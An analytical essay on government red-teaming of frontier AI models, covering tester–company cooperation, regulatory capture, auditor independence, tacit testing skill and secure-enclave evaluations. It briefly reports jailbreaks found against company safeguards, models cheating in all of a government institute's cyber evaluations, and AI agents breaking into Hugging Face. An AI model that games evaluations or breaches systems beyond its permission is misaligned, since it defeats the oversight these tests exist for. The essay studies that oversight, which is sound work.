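| Attacks tailored to Anthropic's defences | Perhaps, if the team had the design documents and enough time |
| The jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards | Unclear. Anthropic doesn't say at what stage the testers found it |
| OpenAI's custom test configurations | No. OpenAI built them in response to earlier results |
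| Attacks on safeguards that the company had just repaired | No. These need at least a second round |
| Evidence that OpenAI's safeguards became harder to beat | No. This needs a comparison over time |

Repeated testing seems to have mattered most for repairs. One round can show that a safeguard is broken, but it takes another to find out whether the repair works. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, described the exchange in News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "They try to fix it, report something back to us".

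Much of the rest may have come from access, which is easy to confuse with repetition because the companies provided both. A contract could in principle give a team of strangers the same prototypes, documents and classifier scores for two weeks, but it is less clear that a company would sign one. Anthropic gave deeper access as the collaboration went on, which would be expected if trust had to come first. But the companies were also releasing more capable models during those months and had growing reasons of their own to want the safeguards attacked.

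Anthropic's public bug bounties, which pay anyone who finds a flaw, allow a rough comparison between specialist teams and strangers. Anthropic says the bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle problems. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures, and the specialists differ from the public in skill and access as well as in familiarity.

Nearly all of this information comes from the parties themselves. The AI Security Institute published only a short note that referred readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published two weeks later, is also a short note that refers readers to those posts. Neither company's post compares the attack success rates in the first and last rounds, which would best show what the months of work achieved.

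Still, the posts are a partial answer to TIME's complaint in January 2025 that UK AISI had not yet shown it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. The companies named specific kinds of flaws and specific repairs, and admitted weaknesses they could have kept to themselves. But they had less reason to be frank about any meetings that led nowhere.

### Why trust might hold

A company that hands over its list of known weaknesses takes a risk, which non-disclosure agreements reduce but don't remove. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) explains why both sides might behave well anyway, even if neither is public-spirited, as long as they expect to deal with each other again.

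John Scholz, writing about agencies that enforce rules, explained the problem using the example of a manufacturer and a pollution agency in California. The firm can comply in good faith or evade, and the agency can be flexible or insist on the letter of the rules. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The figures below are his illustrative estimates of the firm's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution.

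| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

If they meet only once, the firm saves money by evading and the agency cuts more pollution by being strict, no matter what the other side does. They end up fighting, which costs $3 million and cuts 75 tons of pollution, although both would prefer to cut 100 tons for $2 million. In a real case behind the example, each side had to act before it could be sure of the other. The firm wrote formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

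A firm's incentive to evade changes when it deals with the agency repeatedly. The agency might start out flexible and then treat the firm as the firm treated it last time, a strategy known as tit for tat. A firm that evades then saves money once but faces stricter treatment in the next round. Whether evading is worthwhile depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds.

In a simplified version of the argument, let *v* be the value to one side of each round of cooperation, compared with no cooperation. Let *g* be that side's extra gain from a betrayal, after which cooperation ends. Let *d* be the value it places on the next round, as a fraction of what the same round would be worth today, given impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

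A betrayer gives up *dv* in the next round, *d*²*v* in the one after that, and so on. The total loss is *dv*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation therefore holds when

*g* ≤ *dv*/(1 − *d*).

In Scholz's pollution example, *v* and *g* are both $1 million for the firm, so *d* has to be at least 0.5. He estimated that *d* was about 0.8 for an average industrial firm, well above that minimum.

In AI testing, either side can betray the other. An institute could leak news of a flaw or use what it learned to embarrass the company. A company could supply a doctored version of its model, or hide a problem that might delay a launch. Each side has its own *v* and *g*, and the condition must hold for both. The company's *v* includes free testing by people with national security expertise, and the institute's *v* is mainly access.

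Suppose, for illustration, that *v* = 1 and *g* = 4, so that betrayal brings in four times as much as a round of cooperation. Then *d* must be at least 0.8 for cooperation to last. If there is also a 30% chance in each round that politics will end the partnership, *d* can't be higher than 0.7, even for a side with unlimited patience. Future cooperation is then worth at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which is less than the 4 gained from betrayal. Cooperation therefore fails because the partnership's future is too uncertain, even if both sides are as honest as before.

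Nobody has measured these quantities for CAISI or UK AISI, so the example can't be used to predict whether a particular partnership will last, but it does show what to look at. Non-disclosure agreements lower *g* by making betrayal less rewarding. Expert testing that a company can't get elsewhere raises *v*. A director who leaves after four days probably lowers *d*, because companies wonder who will be in charge next.

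Scholz also notes that an expected change can damage cooperation before it happens. If a company believes that a new government will close the institute next spring, it has reason to start holding things back this winter. The American agreements nevertheless survived the change of administration in January 2025, in renegotiated form. Either the companies never thought a breakdown was very likely, or they had less to gain from bad behaviour than the company in the example.

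Frequent contact should help, because betrayal brings a larger gain when it takes longer to discover. Scholz represents this delay as a longer round. If a firm's *d* is 0.8 when the agency learns within a year what the firm has done, *d* falls to 0.64 when learning this takes two years. In the illustrative case above, that drop would be enough to end cooperation. Weekly meetings with engineers make it harder for a company to pass off a doctored model for long. They do much less to prevent a leak, since the person who leaks a safeguard's design gets the whole benefit at once.

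CAISI has announced testing agreements with five companies, and this small number is an advantage too. Scholz cites a count in which the federal workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, had 1,515 sites for every inspector. California's more cooperative milk and dairy inspectors had 63 each, few enough for an inspector to get to know them.

The institutes fit Scholz's model less well on punishment. The agency in his model can respond to evasion with inspections and fines, and he thinks most firms' good behaviour depends on that threat. UK AISI and CAISI have no such powers over the companies they test. They can stop helping a company or publish something unflattering, but either response puts their access at risk. A company can respond to an institute's bad behaviour by withholding its next model. This imbalance was visible in 2023, when Britain asked for model weights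 and then decided it had been wrong to ask.

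## The view that testers should keep their distance

Britain dropped its request for model weights in 2023 because it needed the companies' goodwill. People who want testers to keep their distance worry that a government with that need will also go easy on the companies in its findings. Their argument has four premises:

1. Under a voluntary agreement, testers can examine the next model only if the company lets them.
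2. A company is less likely to let them if their last report embarrassed it or delayed a launch.
3. Testers know this, so they have a reason to soften what they write.
4. Testers and companies deal with each other mostly in private, so the public can't tell when this has happened.

If all of this is right, a close relationship is a drawback. Testing may require some closeness, but a government should limit it.

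Testers can soften their findings without lying. They can call a flaw moderate instead of serious, leave an awkward subject out of the test plan, or agree to publish after the launch. This can happen without any threat from the company if testers worry that it will give them its next model late.

Access is voluntary, and its terms are mostly private. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies usually grant outsiders non-public access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that companies can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), leading AI companies agreed in August 2026 to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

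There is less evidence that testers soften their findings. A timid institute would be unlikely to publish a finding like UK AISI's on GPT-6 Astra and supply-chain attacks. CAISI's focus on Chinese models, whose developers it doesn't depend on, fits the argument, but the administration's reported order to stop publishing on leading models is a simpler explanation.

### How a company can capture its testers

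Regulatory capture usually refers to agencies that make or enforce rules. UK AISI and CAISI do neither, but they can give a company a favourable judgement to show to customers and legislators.

The oldest version of the theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want because they can offer politicians votes and money. An industry may also offer an individual official a later job. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) put the pay of leading AI researchers in the private sector at up to nearly $1 million a year, far more than a government institute can offer.

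People move between AI companies and the government bodies that test their models. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became CAISI's head of AI safety in 2024, and Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, later joined Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026.

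None of these moves shows that anyone softened a finding. A tester who hopes for a job on a company's red team might do best by breaking its safeguards as impressively as possible. The effect of such a hope is less clear for an official who decides how to word a report or when to release it.

Officials can also come to share a company's outlook even when they gain nothing by it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors given a badge and a desk would enjoy the Friday drinks and soon find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita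 law professor at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Evaluators can have close ties to AI companies without working in their offices. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. Refusing the companies' money removes one source of influence, but it does little to reduce the influence of marriages, friendships and former colleagues.

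Even a tester with no friends or job prospects at a company depends on it for information. The company chooses which version of the model to send and explains how the safeguards work, so the tester may look mainly for failures that the company's engineers have already thought of. More documents don't necessarily help. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. An auditor given that many will probably ask the company which ones matter. UK AISI designs its tests before it receives the model, which offers some protection.

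### What companies have done with voluntary access

In its early days, UK AISI depended heavily on AI companies to share their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given it models before release, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any that weren't already on the market, according to Haven. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said in April that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

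Access then improved, and by December UK AISI and CAISI had tested OpenAI's o1 together, so the slow start looks more like early difficulties than refusal. Still, the companies decided how long the delay lasted, and Britain could only keep asking for access.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with governments and each other. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 indicators, using what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

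That result is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because the companies hadn't promised to publicise what they told governments and some may have shared information quietly. But OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points by signing memoranda with CAISI, which shows that they had agreed to give access but not how frank they were. By the same rule, Google and Microsoft would probably pass now, since both signed agreements in May 2026. The more lasting criticism from Wang and colleagues is that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

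Industry can also influence the terms of testing before anyone has written a report. A draft of the June 2026 executive order gave the government 90 days to review the most capable models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed version allowed 30, after objections from industry figures including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Thirty days is enough for most of the tests UK AISI has described, so the shorter window may do little damage. But it would rule out a long trial of whether the model helps people do a dangerous task better, if the trial couldn't start until the government received the model.

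### Who should choose and pay the testers

Governments could reduce a company's influence by changing who selects the testers and who pays them. The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Whose goodwill the tester still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by UK AISI or CAISI | The government | The government | The company's, for access |
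| External auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | The company's, for access and for future work |
| Federally funded research centres | The US Defense Department | The federal government | The sponsoring agency's, and the company's while access is voluntary |
| A clearinghouse that assigns auditors | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through a common fee | The companies', since they could decline to take part |

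President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

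The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but no date binds the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out. Each company hires its own auditor, which in the ordinary way of such contracts means paying it too. An auditor who wants the contract again next year therefore has a more direct reason to be gentle than a government tester has. (Experiments in other industries have measured how much this matters.)

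The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that a company could hire the firm that had helped design its controls, or that an auditor could agree to a scope that left out major risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted a similar omission in that year's White House commitments, which called for outside oversight without saying who would do it.

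Another possibility is a testing body run by the industry as a whole. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. No single company could dismiss its tester, but the testers would still work for the companies collectively.

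The Federation of American Scientists has published two proposals that would put more distance between testers and companies. Under the first, by Mingyan Liu, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models. Contractors run these centres for the government under agreements that restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on fees from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about a model.

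Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive early access to powerful models. The public wouldn't learn from these criteria what qualifies a centre to assess a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. This relationship is supposed to help the centre recruit experts, understand the agency's needs and give objective advice. The model is based on the assumption that closeness and independence can go together, at least when the close partner is a government agency. That does little to reassure someone who fears political pressure more than commercial pressure, especially now that CAISI's staff report to the White House.

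The second proposal, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, responds to that fear. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They propose an opt-in scheme, which participating companies would pay into, where a federal clearinghouse accredits private auditors and assigns them to companies so that no company can shop for a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests instead that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch. They disagree partly about whom testers most need to be independent from.

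In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite suggested having a third party watch the regulator instead. They accepted Scholz's point that repeated dealings encourage cooperation, but added that the same conditions encourage capture. Under their proposal, a public-interest group such as an environmental organisation would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to go to court.

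For AI testing, the group would need to see the testers' drafts and the company's comments, but not a working jailbreak. Even so, each additional reader makes a leak more likely and gives the company a reason to disclose less. The right to go to court would also achieve little at present, because a voluntary agreement gives the group hardly any rules to enforce.

None of these proposals by itself requires a company to hand over its next model. A law requiring access would, and it would do more to weaken testers' motive for softening their findings than changing who pays them. But a legal duty isn't enough if the agency is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under it, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline.

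### What distance would cost

Defenders of close contact reply that keeping testers at a distance would make them worse at their work. Some of the failures in OpenAI's safeguards, for instance, would have been much harder to find without special access. Chiodo dislikes auditors joining staff for drinks, but he also told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

Distance would also shrink the pool of testers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and much of that expertise is inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. That is milder than a ban, but a researcher who spends a year away from frontier models will return with somewhat dated skills. Research centres might ease the shortage. According to the Federation of American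 Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, they can compete with industry for staff more freely than a government office can.

The other part of the reply is that a tester can work closely with a company's engineers and still judge their work independently. An institute could have one team work with the company and another decide how serious the findings are. The company could correct factual errors without having a say in the conclusions. Before a test, UK AISI drafts the headline claims it expects to make. This also helps, because reviewers can ask why a claim later became milder.

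Under a similar protection in Amodei's plan, evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this limit would work in practice, because she expects political and commercial considerations to shape redactions.

These measures address friendship between testers and engineers better than they address the institute's dependence on the company. Even a reviewer who has never met the company's engineers works for an institute that needs access to the next model. The argument for compulsory access therefore still holds, but the argument for keeping testers away from engineers looks much weaker.

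### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Comparing the reports of close and distant testers wouldn't isolate the effect of distance, because close testers usually get better access too. A fairer trial would give both teams the same access to a system in which a third party had planted known weaknesses. The organisers would record how many weaknesses each team found and how many it included in its final report.

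Suppose the trial planted 20 weaknesses. A team that had worked with the company for a year might find 15 and report 12, while a team of strangers might find 9 and report them all. The first team would be less candid but more useful, unless the three it left out were the most dangerous. So the trial would also have to record how severe each weakness was and whether the report described it accurately.

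The institutes could look for evidence in their own files without running a trial. They could compare drafts written before and after the company commented, and count how often a finding became milder without new evidence. They could also check whether companies gave them fewer days to test the next model after a harsh report than after a mild one, allowing for rushed launches. Outsiders would need to see those files to trust the result, and an institute could release them once attackers could no longer use the flaws they describe.

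## Can the skill of testing an AI model be written down?

A government that wants its testers to keep their distance from AI companies needs to know how much of the job new testers could learn from documents. If a good manual is enough, an institute can replace staff who leave and send a new team to each company, but it loses more with each resignation if people learn to test mainly by working beside an experienced tester.

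### Polanyi's hammer and the TEA laser

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In one of his examples, a carpenter driving in a nail watches the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer, although the feel of the hammer guides his hand. Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that Polanyi thought all knowledge has a tacit part. Even a formula or a map means nothing to someone who lacks the skill to read it.

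If Polanyi is right, nobody can write down a skill completely, because the reader always has to supply some of it. Written instructions can still be useful, as recipes are to cooks. For AI testing, the practical question is how much a competent reader would still lack after reading everything available.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) examined this question by studying laboratories that were trying to copy a new device, the TEA laser, which is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory got one running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

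In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he later visited five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there. Even after a visit, people often failed and visited again, because those with the working laser didn't fully understand why it worked. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four theories, which contradicted each other.

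The electrodes show how this could go wrong. A laboratory with a working laser passed on equations for their shape, and also gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. Meanwhile, two other laboratories had lasers that worked well with cruder electrodes: a British one had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

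Rivalry explains some of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. So the early papers are weak evidence of how much a willing author could have written down. Collins did find one much fuller article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

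### Greasing a thread in Glasgow

Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck. They call the measure of this Q, and a higher Q means longer ringing. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody outside Moscow could get above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group in Glasgow finally exceeded that lower figure.

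Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, but measured only about 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They believed him because they had watched him work. He came back in June 1999 with another crystal, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

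Most of what they learned from him can be written down in a sentence or two, once someone knows that it matters. They learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread, to use fine Chinese silk instead of piano wire, and to pump out air for an hour and a quarter before a trial run instead of two and a half hours. They also learned to grease the thread, if necessary by running it behind an ear. This worked only for people with the right sort of skin, and the laboratory notebook recorded whose grease was on which thread. The right amount of grease was harder to put into words. One of the Glasgow scientists could judge it by looking at the band left on the crystal, but couldn't say how much it should be.

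The group also learned patience. Before the visits, they might get the same reading several times in a morning and accept it as the answer. Checkhov would keep changing small things for days before he believed a result.

This lesson applies fairly well to AI testing. Energy can leak out of a ringing crystal in many ways but can hardly leak in, so a clumsy experimenter nearly always gets a reading that is too low. Similarly, a clumsy tester will usually underestimate a model, because many mistakes can make a capable model fail but few can make an incapable one succeed. A tester who settles for the first stable score may report the limit of her own skill as the limit of the model.

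Collins uses "trust" here to mean the Glasgow group's confidence that the Russian result was real. That is different from a company's willingness to show testers something they could misuse, but it also affected the work by giving the group a reason to keep trying after months of failure. Collins suggests scientists could supply some of this confidence on paper by reporting how hard an experiment is. They could write, for instance, that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. Testing institutes already do a little of this. UK AISI reported that it needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, though that figure would be more useful with a count of the failed approaches.

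Personal contact may not have been necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had also matched the Russian results, using a tungsten wire.

### The weapons designer's textbook

Both of Collins's cases involve small groups working with little money. Nuclear weapons laboratories had far more reason to write everything down, and the means to do it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of these laboratories, including weapons designers and computing specialists, for a study first published in 1995. A version of it appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

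The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would explode. They still considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured energy, and they relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". The designers estimated that a newcomer with the right scientific background took five years to become useful, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

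The spread of the atomic bomb points the same way, though less clearly. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how can't explain all of it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the bomb in America, so having some people with experience was evidently not enough either.

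The designers' testimony also calls for caution because, as MacKenzie acknowledges, some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests. People who want to continue testing have a motive for saying that nothing on paper can replace it. An AI testing institute is in a similar position when it asks for more time and deeper access because its work takes skill. The claim may well be true, but a finance ministry would be right to ask for evidence.

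### Unwritten, unwritable or withheld

In all these cases, people lacked knowledge that somebody else had, but for different reasons. In his sapphire study, Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that can pass between people during a visit. The laboratory examples in the table come from his two studies, except the last, which is a general example he gives. The AI testing examples are invented.

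| Kind of knowledge | In the laboratory | In AI testing | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Laser builders volunteered nothing to rivals | A company keeps quiet about a weak filter | Yes, if its owner allows it |
| Not mentioned, because the expert doesn't realise the learner needs it | Checkhov's short thread | A tester always restarts the model after a certain error | Yes, once somebody asks |
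| Easier to show than to describe | The right amount of grease | What an almost successful attack looks like | Partly, with recorded examples |
| Unrecognised even by the expert | An electrical property of the laser's transformer | A habit of phrasing that happens to raise scores | Only after somebody discovers it |
| Beyond anyone's present understanding | Speaking a native language correctly | Sensing that a fluent answer is evasive | Perhaps never in full |

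Only the bottom row resists writing in principle, and Collins found that it played no major part in the sapphire case. His studies therefore give good evidence that written accounts usually leave out something important. They give much less evidence that a determined author couldn't have included it. (He later argued that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to individuals, according to Taber, who reviewed his 2010 book on the subject.)

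Concealed knowledge should be treated separately from tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. If a company's lawyers forbid its engineers to discuss a filter, the obstacle is permission, so more writing won't help. The government needs a better agreement or a law.

### The economists' reply

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, describe themselves as sceptical of how fellow economists use the word "tacit". In Kimble's summary, they divide knowledge into what is already written down, what could be written down but isn't, and what nobody can express. They set aside the third kind as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second. Whether anyone writes that knowledge down depends on the costs and benefits.

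They also warn that outsiders can mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge. A group's members may have learned a manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more. A visitor who sees them working without documents then wrongly concludes that none exist.

In *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, Cowan and Foray (1997) divide the work of writing down a skill into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it and writing messages in that language. In a young field, people may still disagree about the language. Somebody also has to keep the document up to date, which takes the most work when the activity is changing quickly.

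A rough calculation shows what this implies for AI testing. Suppose that a guide takes *F* days to write and *m* days a month to maintain, that it attracts *n* new readers a month and saves each of them *s* days, and that it stays useful for *T* months. Writing it is worthwhile if

*nsT* > *F* + *mT*.

Suppose a guide takes 30 days to write (*F*) and 2 days a month to keep up to date (*m*), and saves each new reader 5 days (*s*). A general guide to testing AI agents, with ten new readers a month for a year, saves 600 days and takes 54 days of work. A guide to the weak points of one company's filter might have one new reader a month and last three months before the company replaces the filter. It saves 15 days and takes 36. These figures are invented, but the contrast should hold under any reasonable change to them. Testers have good reason to write down general methods, but much less reason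 to write down what they have learned about a particular company's safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI built up this company-specific knowledge over months of work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The inequality leaves out the danger that a written record will miss vital knowledge. Kimble cites Xerox, whose early efforts to record its employees' knowledge captured how the company thought people should do the work but missed what they had learned on the job, which later proved vital. An institute that trained newcomers only from its manual could lose the skills the manual left out without noticing.

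### Why elicitation is a craft

Elicitation depends on skill more than any other stage of a test, because nobody can tell the tester when she has reached the limit of what a model can do.

Two of the things that make a large difference to a model's score, the number of attempts and the amount of computing allowed, are easy to record in a table and take no skill to copy. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt was 30%, a team that tried only once would have had a 70% chance of seeing no success, compared with about 17% for a team that tried five times.

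It is much harder to record how a tester chooses the next prompt. The AI Security Institute writes guidelines before a test, but they don't cover how a tester should react to what a particular model does. The institute also considers it an open question how much effort testers should spend tailoring prompts to each model. If they spend a week on one model and a day on another, some of the difference in scores may come from the testers' effort.

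Experience with one kind of task doesn't always carry over to another, either. The institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a tester who has found the model's limit in one area can't assume she knows it in another.

The company has usually worked with the model for longer than any outsider, so the institute asks companies which elicitation techniques work and what their own tests showed. If the company's engineers got a model to solve half of a set of problems and the government's testers got it to solve a tenth, the testers know they have probably missed something. A distant team without those figures might publish the lower number in good faith. This is one of the stronger practical arguments for contact with a company's staff, though the company could send much of the information in a document.

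None of this measures how much a skilled tester adds. Measuring that would require several teams to test the same model with the same tools, computing budget and number of days. Some teams would have only the written guidance, and others would also have an experienced tester. If all the teams got about the same score, the guidance would contain most of what mattered.

### Inspect, and handing the work to machines

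UK AISI has put a good deal of its testing method into software. It writes its tests in Inspect, its own open-source framework, which handles prompts, multi-turn conversations, grading by AI, and the software that lets a model use tools. If a tester finds a better way for a model to recover from an error, she can add it to that software. A tester elsewhere can use the improvement without knowing why it helps or speaking to her.

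Experts also write down their judgement in the marking schemes they prepare for an AI marker. The AI Security Institute's staff compare the AI's marks with those of human experts and use the comparison to revise its instructions. The institute also suggests taking questions from recordings of amateurs using AI systems, because an expert may find it hard to imagine how an amateur would word a question.

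AI can now do some of the attacking, as it did in the government tests of ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers. A tester with a model like Mythos Preview, which can complete a whole simulated network attack, doesn't have to write down or even know how to carry out each step.

Steinmueller observes in *Economics of knowledge codification* that more tacit knowledge can be written down as the technology for codifying it improves. AI has greatly increased how much of the knowledge used in model testing can be written down. But somebody still has to choose which harms are worth testing for and notice when a result is false. UK AISI discovered that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which suggests that false results are getting harder to notice. Automation may also leave fewer people with the experience to notice them, if newcomers no longer spend their first years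 running attacks by hand.

### A test in a sealed computer

Software can also replace some of the trust needed between testers and companies. UK AISI has had to rely on companies' promises not to log its questions. An experiment it ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, may offer a way to rely on fewer such promises. Beers and Toner (2025) describe how it worked in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

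The experiment used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Anthropic loaded a model into it, and UK AISI loaded biology questions and answers, along with code to feed the questions to the model. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. The enclave then ran the test and produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both had approved. This kept the questions hidden from Anthropic and the model's weights hidden from UK AISI. Once everything was loaded, the run took less than two hours.

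Neither side in the experiment had a real secret to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the biology questions were also public. Beers and Toner say that the basic research problems are solved but that the largest models will need significant engineering work. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure works, but weak evidence that a company would use it for an unreleased model.

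An enclave would be most useful for a fixed set of sensitive questions. The company would never see the questions, so it couldn't train its next model on them, and the testers wouldn't have to rely on anyone's assurance that it hadn't. In the earlier model of repeated dealings, the enclave lowers the gain from betrayal by making some betrayals impossible.

It is less suited to elicitation. In the experiment, Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code, and in a test of an AI agent that code may contain much of the testers' know-how. A tester who wanted to change the software around the model after each failure would also need the company to approve each new version. OpenMined is working on ways to keep the code private and has proposed checks that would stop a company from swapping in a different model for the one under test.

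Even with a perfect enclave, the company could still refuse testers' questions. Beers and Toner note that in every use of OpenMined's system so far, the model's owner could reject any question, and they suggest legislation as a backstop. The technology can replace some of the trust in a testing relationship, but people still have to negotiate access and agree on the test.

### The nuclear classifier

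Knowledge stayed where it was in the enclave, but Anthropic needed to use what officials knew at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. This made Anthropic and the NNSA's task harder. Anthropic wanted to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons without blocking students, doctors and engineers. The NNSA knew which questions were worrying, but much of what it knew was classified, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations.

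NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, they then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a classification level that let the company see it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and tested it with hundreds of prompts they generated from the NNSA's examples. The NNSA checked the classifier's answers, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

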